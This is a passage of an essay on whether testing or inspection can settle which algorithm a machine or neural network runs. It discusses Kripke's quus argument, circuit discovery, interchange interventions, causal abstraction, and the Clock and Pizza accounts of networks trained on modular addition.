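They propose limiting distance instead, by assuming that each state of the real machine can be reached by some string from P followed by at most k further symbols. Their example is a 55-state model of the FreeBSD operating system's TCP server, which handles internet connections and has 13 possible inputs. If k is 2, machines that meet the assumption can have up to 9,309 states. They prove that the W-method and several related methods already catch every faulty machine of this kind, although the older guarantee for the same tests stopped at 57 states. This is an improvement for faults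 a few steps off the normal path, but it doesn't help with our rival, whose inverted states lie 999 symbols beyond the nearest string in P.

The tests can be useful even when the assumption is false. Vaandrager and Melse describe experiments in which Felix Hübner and colleagues planted bugs in software for a train speed monitor and an airbag controller. The W-method's tests were considerably better than random ones at finding the bugs, including those the guarantee doesn't cover. But the planted bugs looked like accidental faults, and a combination lock would be much harder to detect.

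The method is of little use for a large neural network. A network that carries even 1,000 bits of memory from one input to the next has up to 2^1000 states, so any safe limit is far too large to use. The number of tests also grows with the number of possible input symbols. A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, two surplus states multiply the number of tests by 2.5 billion. The method also requires an exact specification of what the network should output, which usually nobody has.

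### A broken adder or a working machine for something else

Opening the box would expose Moore's rival, because the examiner would find ten more memory cells than a parity counter needs. But it wouldn't solve a problem that the philosopher Saul Kripke raised in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Kripke said the book presents "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*).

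Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. In the version that Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, gives, a sceptic asks how you know that by "plus" you used to mean addition and not *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum you have done fits both rules. This sum is new to you, so you can't say that you once told yourself to answer 125. Saying that you are following the same rule as before doesn't settle the answer either, because your past sums don't show which rule that was. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* reproduces a passage in which Kripke points out that his past self supplied only a finite number of examples.

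So far this resembles Moore's theorem, with a person in place of the machine. Kripke's argument about machines goes further. He made it in a long footnote to the book and in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs. Kripke was attacking functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, much as a step in a program is.

Physical machines have limited memory, so none can compute the product of every pair of numbers. Burgess invents *nultiplication*, which gives the same results as multiplication for numbers below some enormous N and gives zero otherwise. If nobody ever enters a number as large as N, a calculator's outputs won't show whether it multiplies or nultiplies.

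Physical machines also break. Suppose a worn part makes an adding machine output 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. We could call it a broken adder or a working machine that computes quus. Both descriptions fit the same object, with the same gears in the same positions, so further measurement can't settle which is correct. For Burgess, the crucial point of Kripke's argument is that "malfunctioning" does not name a physical property of a machine. A machine malfunctions *as an implementation of a particular program*, and this one malfunctions as an adder but not as a quus machine. He adds that, strictly, we must also say how we are construing the object as an implementation, which an implementation map specifies.

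The logic gate's two descriptions, AND and OR, both fitted everything it did. The ambiguity here is different, because one description fits the machine only if we count some of its outputs as errors, and the question is what justifies doing so.

### What the replies assume

One answer appeals to a machine's *dispositions*, meaning what it would do in circumstances that may never arise. On this view, a calculator adds if it would give the right sum for any two numbers, provided it didn't break down or run out of memory. This covers sums that nobody has tried, much as Chalmers used facts about what a rock would do to deny that it runs every program. But the worn machine is disposed to output 5 for 68 and 57. We can dismiss this as a breakdown only if we have already decided that the machine is supposed to add, which is what we were trying to determine.

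*Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the standard account of computing a function can escape this circle with a minor elaboration. An engineer might also try to define ideal conditions without mentioning malfunction, using purely physical terms such as a certain voltage and gear teeth of a certain length. But someone would still have to choose the conditions, and a person who included the worn gear among them would conclude that the machine computes quus.

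For a manufactured calculator, most people would ask what its makers intended. The worn machine is a broken adder because they built it to add. Kripke accepts that we normally talk about machines this way, but points out that it gives no answer for a machine that fell from the sky, or for a brain. Ruth Millikan has suggested that evolutionary history can replace a designer's intentions, at least for some words and concepts. Burgess denies that natural selection supplies purposes. He thinks it lets us say that hearts move blood around the body, but not that this is what they are for. Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke's paradox and the Church-Turing thesis*, makes a narrower objection to Millikan's suggestion, that a recent concept such as "wicket keeper" has no distinctive evolutionary past.

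Even when there is a designer, the reply assumes that they had addition definitely in mind, and Kripke's sceptic would ask what made that so. In everyday engineering we can reasonably assume this. The designers' intentions settle less for a trained neural network, because its engineers choose a task and training data but do not write the procedure. We may learn from their intentions which outputs are mistakes, but not which computation the network ought to be running.

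We might instead choose the simplest function that roughly fits the machine's behaviour. Addition has a shorter definition than quus, and the parity counter has 2 states while its rival has 2,001. Kripke replied that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that a human measure would itself need interpreting. Counting states avoids some of this problem, because the smallest number of states that can reproduce a given behaviour doesn't depend on notation. But it doesn't tell us how many errors to accept in exchange for a simpler description. A one-state machine that always outputs "even" is simpler than a parity counter and matches its output about half the time on random input. We would reject it as a description of the counter, but only because we think an error rate of about half is too high.

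Followers of the philosopher David Lewis hold that some distinctions are more natural than others, regardless of what people find simple, and that our imperfect behaviour picks out the natural function nearby. If addition is natural in this sense and quus is not, the worn machine can still count as an adder. Burgess says he can respond to this idea only with an incredulous stare. An examiner would have a more practical difficulty, since the theory provides no way to measure naturalness.

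The remaining reply is that the machine adds if it follows an algorithm for addition. Kripke considered a human version, in which someone adds by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. He answered that the sceptic can ask whether the person was counting or *quounting*, which is like counting except that it gives 5 for any heap made by joining two heaps when one of them had 57 or more marbles. Sprevak agrees that the appeal to an algorithm fails on its own, but argues that it succeeds if the algorithm's basic terms already have definite meanings, because those meanings settle which algorithm someone is following.

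An examiner is in roughly this position if they can open a machine and have settled which states of each part count as which values, and what counts as each part working normally. They can then look for a step that checks whether either number is 57 or more, which a quus machine needs and an adder does not.

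## A small network that fits several algorithms

An examiner can inspect the inside of a neural network more completely than that of any adding machine. The network is a stack of layers, each made of units called *neurons*. Every neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function such as max(0, x), which turns negative sums into 0. The result is the neuron's *activation*.

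*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reading and overwriting every activation in a network is enough to determine which algorithm it runs. The team used networks small enough to list candidate explanations and check them one by one. These networks compute Boolean functions, which turn 0s and 1s into 0s and 1s. The main example computes XOR, with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. The team calls an explanation *identifiable*, a term from statistics, if no other explanation meets the same standards.

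### Circuits and interchange interventions

Researchers reverse-engineer trained networks in two ways. Some first look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces the behaviour by itself, and then ask what its neurons represent. Others start with an algorithm and search the network for states that could serve as the algorithm's intermediate values.

Circuits have to pass a simple test. The examiner cuts away everything outside the circuit, runs what is left, and counts the inputs on which it disagrees with the whole network:

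circuit error = (inputs on which circuit and network disagree) / (all inputs tested).

A circuit with an error of zero is *perfect*. To interpret one, Méloux and colleagues chose a cut-off for each neuron and counted activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. They accepted a set of cut-offs if each neuron's value always matched the output of some logic gate applied to the values of the neurons feeding it. The cut-offs are an implementation map, as defined for the logic gate.

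This test looks only at ordinary runs of the network, which can leave open which neuron does what. Suppose someone builds a network in which two neurons, p and q, both compute a + b from the inputs a and b. The output is

1 − max(0, 1 − p) − max(0, q − 1),

and anything above one half counts as 1.

| Inputs a, b | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
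| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The network computes XOR, which is 1 when "a OR b" is 1 and "a AND b" is 0. Perhaps p represents the OR, with 1 and 2 both meaning 1, and q represents the AND, with only 2 meaning 1. The roles may also be reversed. Both interpretations fit every ordinary run because p and q are equal on every input.

An *interchange intervention* tells the algorithms apart. The examiner runs the network on a *source* input and records an activation, then runs it on a *base* input with that activation set to the recorded value. Let the source be 0, 0 and the base 0, 1. On the source, p is 0. On the base, p would be 1, but the examiner sets it to 0 and leaves q at 1. The output is then 1 − 1 − 0, which is 0. If p carries the OR, the output should be 0, because the intervention changes the OR from 1 to 0. If p carries the AND, the output should stay at 1, because the AND is 0 for both inputs.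 Since the output is 0, p does not carry the AND.

*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs of base and source inputs for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. With four possible inputs, there are 16 pairs. The network gives the predicted answer for all 16 if p stands for the OR, but for only 6 if p stands for the AND.

The trained networks have the same ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues list 24 consistent interpretations of one perfect circuit. In twelve, the first neuron computes NAND and the second computes NOR (OR followed by NOT), and in the other twelve the two neurons swap roles. The cut-offs imply that each neuron has three activation levels, depending on how many of the inputs are 1. The middle level can be grouped with either the high or the low level, as in Shagrir's three-range device.

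### How many explanations fit

The main XOR network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. Méloux and colleagues also used interchange interventions to test two candidate algorithms on this network. Both reached perfect accuracy, and there were 159 ways of assigning their intermediate values to places in the network. For a second XOR network, they tried all 56 formulas for XOR that its depth allowed.

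| | Perfect circuits | Interpretations per circuit | Algorithms with perfect interchange accuracy | Ways of placing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main XOR network | 85 | 536 | 2 of 2 tested | 159 |
| Second XOR network | 59 | 1,936 | 4 of 56 tested | 12 |
| Average over a batch of networks | 52 | 2,270 | 2.7 | 9.9 |

Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to about 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. The circuit search also skipped the densest circuits, so the full totals would be higher. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one algorithm placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The numbers fell when a network had to compute several gates at once,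 at least up to four, perhaps because it had less spare capacity.

Nobody can list every circuit in a network of realistic size. But Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain a perfect circuit, combining it with any of the 3,209 gives a perfect circuit for the whole network.

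Some of the circuits and algorithms in these totals differ only in minor ways. If a connection makes no difference to the output, a circuit can include it or leave it out, so every idle connection can double the number of perfect circuits. The four algorithms that fitted the second XOR network also overlap. One computes "A OR B" and "NOT (A AND B)", and another uses the same neurons to compute "A AND B" and "NOT (A OR B)". At each neuron, one algorithm's value is the negation of the other's, so the two are strongly equivalent, like the two labellings of the wire w in the three-input circuit. The remaining two algorithms are also relabellings of each other. That leaves six placements instead of twelve, and two algorithms instead of four, one that computes "A OR B" once and one that computes it twice.

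Two algorithms are still more than one, and both passed every interchange. Choosing the simplest explanation might seem an obvious remedy. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should really dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and they report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. (Other researchers compare explanations by the proofs they make possible.)

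### Causal abstraction

Interchange interventions come from a more general theory called *causal abstraction*. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to say what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm. They need two translations. One, τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

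τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the algorithm under ω(i).

The examiner can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it, and will get the same result. This makes precise Chalmers's requirement that a map hold for what a system would do as well as for what it did.

In the simplest version, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show this with a hand-built network that decides whether two numbers, x and y, are equal. One neuron computes max(0, x − y) and another computes max(0, y − x). The two activations are equal (both 0) only when x and y are equal, so the pair of neurons determines the answer, although neither does alone.

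Trained networks often spread each quantity over many neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation is u + v and another's is u − v. Neither activation equals u on its own, but half their sum does. An examiner can still perform an interchange on u by converting the two activations into u and v, replacing u with its value from the source input, and converting back. A conversion like this, which only scales and adds activations, is *linear*. *Distributed alignment search* finds such conversions automatically by adjusting the conversion, without changing the network's weights, until the network's answers after interchanges match the algorithm's.

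The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible conversion between activations and the algorithm's variables, linear or not. The conversion has to be reversible so that the examiner can turn the variables back into activations.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that perform the same task, some reversible map gives perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Under those assumptions, the test can't rule out any algorithm for the task if every reversible map is allowed.

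They make five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, meaning someone could in principle number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with text or digital images. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of that layer's activations must lead to that answer. The network must be big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer. And the network must already give the right answers.

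The proof, in an appendix to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, constructs the map layer by layer. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so the map can assign every pattern its own code number. It puts a code in every coordinate of the converted layer, so any single coordinate identifies the input. If the algorithm needs one coordinate to stand for "a OR b", the examiner can decode that coordinate to identify the input, then look up the value of "a OR b" in a table. The same coordinate could stand for any other function of the input.

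Interchanges create combinations of codes that never occur in an ordinary run. For example, one coordinate might hold the code for the input 0, 0 while the next holds the code for 0, 1. The map has to convert every such combination back into activations, but nothing so far determines which ones. The proof therefore makes every interchange match the algorithm by mapping each combination to unused activations from which the rest of the network produces the answer the algorithm predicts. Unused activations are always available, because uncountably many lead to each answer and only countably many combinations arise.

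The fit comes from the map rather than the network, because whoever constructs the map must already know the algorithm's answer to every interchange. Putnam likewise had to work out the automaton's run before matching it to the rock. Geiger and colleagues regard the result as a stronger version of his argument because it satisfies the causal conditions that philosophers had added to block the original.

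The assumptions do exclude some matches. In the network with p and q, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give p = 1 and q = 1, so the layer doesn't distinguish between them. Another algorithm for XOR computes "a AND NOT b" and "b AND NOT a", then joins the results with OR. Its middle step gives different values for those two inputs, so no map can recover these values from p and q. An examiner who finds that a layer has lost information can therefore rule out some algorithms, whatever maps are allowed. Such losses may be uncommon in language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely lose no information before training, provided that their activations are exact real numbers and not the rounded ones that computers store.

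### Maps that succeed on untrained networks

An existence proof doesn't show whether anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They first used a small trained network that takes four items, each a list of four numbers. It outputs "yes" if the first two items match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One candidate algorithm computes both comparisons as intermediate steps. A second computes only the comparison of the first pair, and a third copies the first item and does everything else in one step.

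With linear maps, the two algorithms that involve comparisons matched the early layers well but the third layer much worse. With flexible non-linear maps, both matched almost perfectly at every layer. Someone who had tried only linear maps might have thought they had found where the network makes its comparisons. The copying algorithm stayed at around 50 percent with every type of map. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a perfect map exists for this algorithm too, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough to find it.

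They then tried untrained networks with random weights. The most flexible map still reached over 80 percent accuracy on the comparison task.

The results were more extreme for language models from the Pythia family, which had between 31 million and 410 million weights. Their task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order or the reverse order the second time. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network already gives the right answers, and the untrained models could not do the task at all. The two smallest models never learned the task, even with full training. Flexible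 maps could still align the algorithm with them, though less accurately than before training.

A perfect score on an untrained model can't be evidence that the model runs the algorithm. The map must be supplying the steps that the model lacks, using whatever information about the sentence remains in the activations. An untrained copy of a network is therefore a useful control. If the same kind of map scores as well on the copy as on the trained network, the score is little evidence of what the network learned.

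### Which maps to allow

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own and came close to perfect only after full training. Another reason to favour linear maps is mechanical. Each neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations before it, so later neurons can directly use a quantity that is encoded linearly. If extracting a quantity takes several layers of extra computation, the network may contain it without ever using it.

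But networks don't have to encode things linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's position in the size of a pattern of activations and its identity in the pattern's direction. A linear map would miss this encoding. They know of no comparable case in a large pretrained language model, which supports the linear restriction for now but doesn't justify it in general. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards linear maps but acknowledge that they can't give a formal reason. In their experiments, even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that linear maps can also supply part of the solution.

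Restricting the maps also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. In the XOR experiments, several algorithms fit the network even though the maps were simpler than most linear ones, since they mostly just split the activations of single neurons into two ranges. Requiring linear maps helps prevent a network from matching every algorithm, but an examiner who finds one good linear match still has to check how many others exist.

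### Carrying over to new inputs and tasks

Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a network can implement an algorithm even when the map between them is complicated, but they say that some true claims of this kind don't explain much. An explanation should help us predict what the system will do in cases we haven't seen.

They illustrate this with two circuits for comparing pairs of binary inputs. The first computes B1, whether the first two inputs are equal, and B2, whether the last two are equal. Its answer, D, is whether B1 equals B2. The second also computes B1, but it computes D directly from all four inputs, and no part of it compares the last two inputs by themselves. Yet a reversible map can recover B2 from the second circuit, because B2 is 1 exactly when B1 and D are equal.

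The map even gives the examiner control over the second circuit. To set B1 to 1 in the first circuit, the examiner overwrites one value. In the second, the examiner must overwrite that value and also rewire D so that it depends only on the last two inputs. By Geiger and colleagues' definition, the second circuit implements the first one's algorithm if the examiner may use maps like this. They expect many readers to disagree, and they attribute this to a sense that the algorithm would poorly explain what the second circuit does.

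The difference could matter when the task changes. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child has a separate step for judging whether the second pair is the same, arrows can replace faces in that step, and we would expect the child to succeed at once. A child who works like the second circuit has no such step to reuse. Success with arrows would favour the first account, and failure would suggest that the child's apparent judgement of sameness was something narrower.

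Examiners can apply the same test to networks by fitting a map on some inputs and trying it on others. In most of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the flexible maps also worked on test sentences they had not been fitted to, even for untrained models. The maps failed when the test sentences used entirely new names. Test inputs therefore have to differ from the fitting inputs in relevant ways, because randomly held-out examples may be too similar to reveal that a map has only adapted to the names it was fitted on.

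Geiger and colleagues also cite experiments by Huang and others, in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price in dollars lies within a range ought to be able to do the same in Turkish lira, and checking whether its states still match the algorithm helps to predict whether it will. Geiger and colleagues add that an explanation should ideally also predict what a system will learn from further training, since two networks that behave the same today may respond differently to the same new examples.

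Success on new inputs is better evidence than success on old ones, but failure is harder to interpret, because the network may not run the algorithm or the map may have missed the right states. The test is also impossible when there are no new inputs. XOR has only four, and Méloux and colleagues used all of them, so this test can't distinguish between the two algorithms that survived in their second network. Adding noise to the inputs during training didn't make the answer unique either. It reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit to 16,400.

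### Living with several explanations

Méloux and colleagues consider whether uniqueness matters. Several explanations may serve equally well for someone who wants to predict or change a network's behaviour. They cite an earlier dispute in which Aleksandar Makelov and others argued that an intervention can change a network's output through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs, so a successful intervention need not show how the network normally works. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied, in part, that an explanation based on such interventions still lets people predict and control the network.

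This is reasonable if the goal is to steer a particular model on familiar inputs, but predicting what a system will do in an unfamiliar situation requires knowing where the explanations diverge.

### Different circuits with the same function

Most of the multiplicity in the XOR networks came from circuits and their interpretations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of larger models, suggests that different circuits often aren't rival explanations. The researchers tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on a simple copying task. After seeing A B C D and later A B C, for example, the model has to produce D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data, using four bands from rare to frequent and a mixed control.

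An automated method found the circuits by removing connections one at a time when doing so had little effect on the output. Three runs for each of the five conditions in each of the five models produced 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens differed from those for common ones and were systematically larger. A researcher comparing diagrams might have concluded that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

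Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other bands. Connections found only in one band's circuit generally helped with the others too. In every model above 70 million weights, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The team also swapped internal states between runs on rare and common tokens, and found them interchangeable. Even repeating the method on the same band produced different circuits that did the same job. Redundancy is probably the reason. When either of two connections is enough without the other, the method has to remove one, and a small difference in the inputs can decide which.

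A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test can detect differences that exist, so the team trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. One cue signalled that the model should copy from the prompt, and another that it should ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. By disabling parts of the network, the team had already confirmed that the rules depended on different components in six of these models. When applied to these models, the test correctly found circuits that differed in both function and structure.

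The result depends on how strictly the examiner isolates a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections the search had removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, and that it hid the pattern they found. Their tests could miss very small differences between bands, and they didn't look for specialisation at particular positions in the text or among features within a single component. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave results consistent with those from the copying task.

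These findings weaken one inference from the XOR experiments. When two searches return different circuits, an examiner should test each circuit under the other's conditions before concluding that there are two mechanisms or that one search is wrong. If the circuits work interchangeably, the connections that most searches find are a better guide than any single diagram.

The study does not establish which algorithm the shared mechanism runs. The states are interchangeable, which shows that the model treats rare and common tokens alike but does not show what the states represent. Two algorithms could give the states different meanings and still predict the same result for every swap the team made. The same ambiguity remained in the second XOR network after all the circuits and relabellings had been accounted for. Resolving it requires specific rival algorithms and an intervention for which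 they predict different results.

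## Networks that learned modular addition and group multiplication

In modular addition, a + b modulo n is the remainder after dividing a + b by n. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Researchers like to train small networks on this task because they can test every possible input. If n is 59, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers to add. Even so, researchers have published competing accounts of how these networks find the answers, and they have also disagreed about how networks do a related task called group multiplication.

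### Clock and Pizza

Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer trained on modular addition and described one procedure for the task in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named that procedure Clock and proposed an alternative, Pizza, for similar networks.

Both procedures begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The network stores two coordinates for each number a, cos(wa) and sin(wa). With w = 30° and n = 12, this puts 0 at 0°, 1 at 30°, 2 at 60° and so on.

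Clock adds the angles. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, so the answer is 1. But the network holds coordinates and not angles, so it needs the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Both involve multiplying a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. An ordinary layer of neurons has no direct way to multiply two inputs. Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to *attention*, the part of a transformer that controls how much information passes from one token to another.

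Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this midpoint is close to the centre of the circle, at an angle of 15°. For 0 and 1, it is also at 15°, but near the rim. For 6 and 7, it is at 195°, directly opposite. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on this line through the centre. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1. Averaging needs no multiplication, and the doubling needs only something like an absolute value, which neurons that apply max(0, x) can easily produce.

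Pizza fails when the two numbers being added are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, although the answers are 0 and 2. When n is 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but many are nearly so. Using several circles, each with a different multiple of the basic angle, reduces the problem because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 percent. With three circles it was 91.4 percent, compared with 100 percent for a Clock network with three circles.

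### Measuring the difference

The network gives every candidate answer c a score and outputs the candidate with the highest score. On a single circle, the two procedures imply different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The factor that Clock and Pizza share equals 1 when c is the right answer. Clock therefore gives the right answer the same score for every pair (a, b), while the score Pizza gives it depends on how far apart a and b are.

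Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measurement called *distance irrelevance*. For each difference a − b, they compute the standard deviation of the right-answer scores across all pairs with that difference. They then average these standard deviations and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. A result near 0 means that the difference accounts for almost all the variation, as in Pizza.

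The other measurement, *gradient symmetricity*, compares the effects of nudging a's point and nudging b's. A value of 1 means the two effects always have the same direction. In Pizza, the later steps receive only the average of the two points, so moving either one has the same effect. In Clock, the effect of moving a's point depends on where b's is, and the two effects generally differ.

| | Network with constant attention | Network with learned attention |
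|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Procedure inferred | Pizza | Clock |

When the researchers isolated one circle of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in its scores, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula.

The symmetry is weaker evidence than it seems, because constant attention gives the two numbers equal weight whatever the network learns. Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding sign of Pizza, and use symmetric gradients only to rule out Clock. Some of their other networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and some fitted neither Clock nor Pizza.

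Clock and Pizza are different algorithms under the definition of strong equivalence, because their intermediate states can't match one for one. Clock sends all pairs with the same sum to the same intermediate point, giving 59 points, while Pizza gives each unordered pair its own midpoint, giving 1,770. This also suggests a more direct checkpoint, in which an examiner reads the activations after the numbers have been combined and sees whether the points form a ring or fill a disc.

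### Does any network run the Clock?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined this checkpoint and found a disc in both kinds of network. They grouped the neurons by the circle they used and analyzed each group's weighted sums before the max(0, x) step. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance in these sums. One of the networks was a model that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. The pattern also held in hundreds of newly trained networks, and the researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

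They also have a mathematical argument. They model the sum in each first-layer neuron as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed angles that the neuron acquires in training. If the two angles are equal, this expands to

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) × cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) × sin φ.

Every neuron in the group is then a mixture of the same two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of Pizza's midpoint. If φ and ψ vary independently, the group keeps all four coordinates and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The torus appeared in networks that received the two numbers side by side, with no attention layer to combine them.

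The model excludes the Clock by assumption, because its neurons add a function of a to a function of b, and the Clock requires multiplying them. The argument therefore depends on evidence that real neurons have this form. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) provides that evidence for several architectures and many training runs. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues had already worked out how such neurons could produce the Pizza score, and *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) summarises their work. If the angles φ are spread evenly around the circle, a suitably weighted sum of the neurons' outputs approximates an integral that is proportional to the Pizza score.

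Some of Zhong and colleagues' evidence is still hard to fit into this picture. When they isolated a single circle in their Clock network, its accuracy did not depend on a − b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that neurons in Clock networks do respond most strongly when a and b are close together, which had been taken as a sign of Pizza. But they found this by summing the activations of a group of neurons, which they acknowledge the network never does, while Zhong and colleagues measured the scores the network produces. Both findings could be true of the same network, in which case a shared disc in the first layer would not explain why the scores behave differently.

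McCracken and colleagues, largely the same team, had made a milder claim a few months earlier. They argued that Clock and Pizza both carry out one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Modulo 6, for example, an even answer must be 0, 2 or 4, and an answer that leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 3 must be 1 or 4, so an answer with both properties must be 4. Because 59 is prime, answers modulo 59 can't be divided into exact sets like these. Instead, each neuron is active for answers that are near one another on its circle, and several circles together single out one answer. The team proved that the number of circles needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of n, and the numbers of circles in trained networks closely fitted a logarithmic curve.

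They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections, which programmers can write with different data structures. The comparison is fair, but it makes "same algorithm" a looser term than strong equivalence, because Clock and Pizza can share an outline and still be different computations. It is still unclear whether networks trained in the ordinary way ever run the Clock. The two papers that most directly address this question come from overlapping teams, so an independent check would be useful.

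### Matrices and cosets

A *group* is a collection of operations. Doing one after another is always equivalent to a single operation in the collection, one operation does nothing, and every operation can be undone by one in the collection. The way we bracket a sequence of operations also mustn't change the result. Addition on a clock face forms a group. So do the six ways to rearrange three objects, where x × y means carrying out y and then x. Unlike in addition, the order matters. The network receives x and y and has to output the single rearrangement equivalent to x × y. The researchers in this dispute mostly worked with five objects, which have 120 rearrangements, but three objects are enough to show both explanations.

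If we put the three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each rearrangement is a movement of the triangle. Three are rotations, by 0°, 120° and 240°, and the other three are reflections, which each swap two corners. Each movement has a matrix, here a 2 × 2 table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined movement. A set of matrices that matches a group in this way is a *representation* of it, and the representation is *irreducible* if it doesn't split into smaller ones.

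Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that networks use such matrices. In their account, the network turns x and y into matrices and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate z by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes z and taking the *trace*, the sum of the diagonal entries. If z is right, the matrices cancel and the trace is 2. Otherwise the product is a rotation, with trace −1, or a reflection, with trace 0. On a clock face, the matrices are all rotations and multiplying them adds their angles, so the procedure becomes the Clock.

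Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion. The six rearrangements fall into three sets of two, according to where they send the object in place 3. Two leave it there, two send it to place 1, and two send it to place 2. The two that leave it there form a group themselves, called a *subgroup*, and the three sets are its *cosets*.

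Cosets let a network find the answer by elimination. Suppose it is testing whether x × y sends the object in place 3 to place 1. If y sends that object to place j, and x sends the object in place i to place 1, then the answer is yes exactly when i = j. One neuron can compute max(0, j − i) and another max(0, i − j). If either is active, the answer is no, and the network can favour the four rearrangements that don't send 3 to 1 over the two that do. After enough such tests, one candidate scores higher than the rest. Wu and colleagues describe the coset account as resting on this kind of pattern, in which each neuron's input weights are nearly constant on cosets and their sum is close to zero when the product belongs to a particular coset.

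### The same interventions on another group

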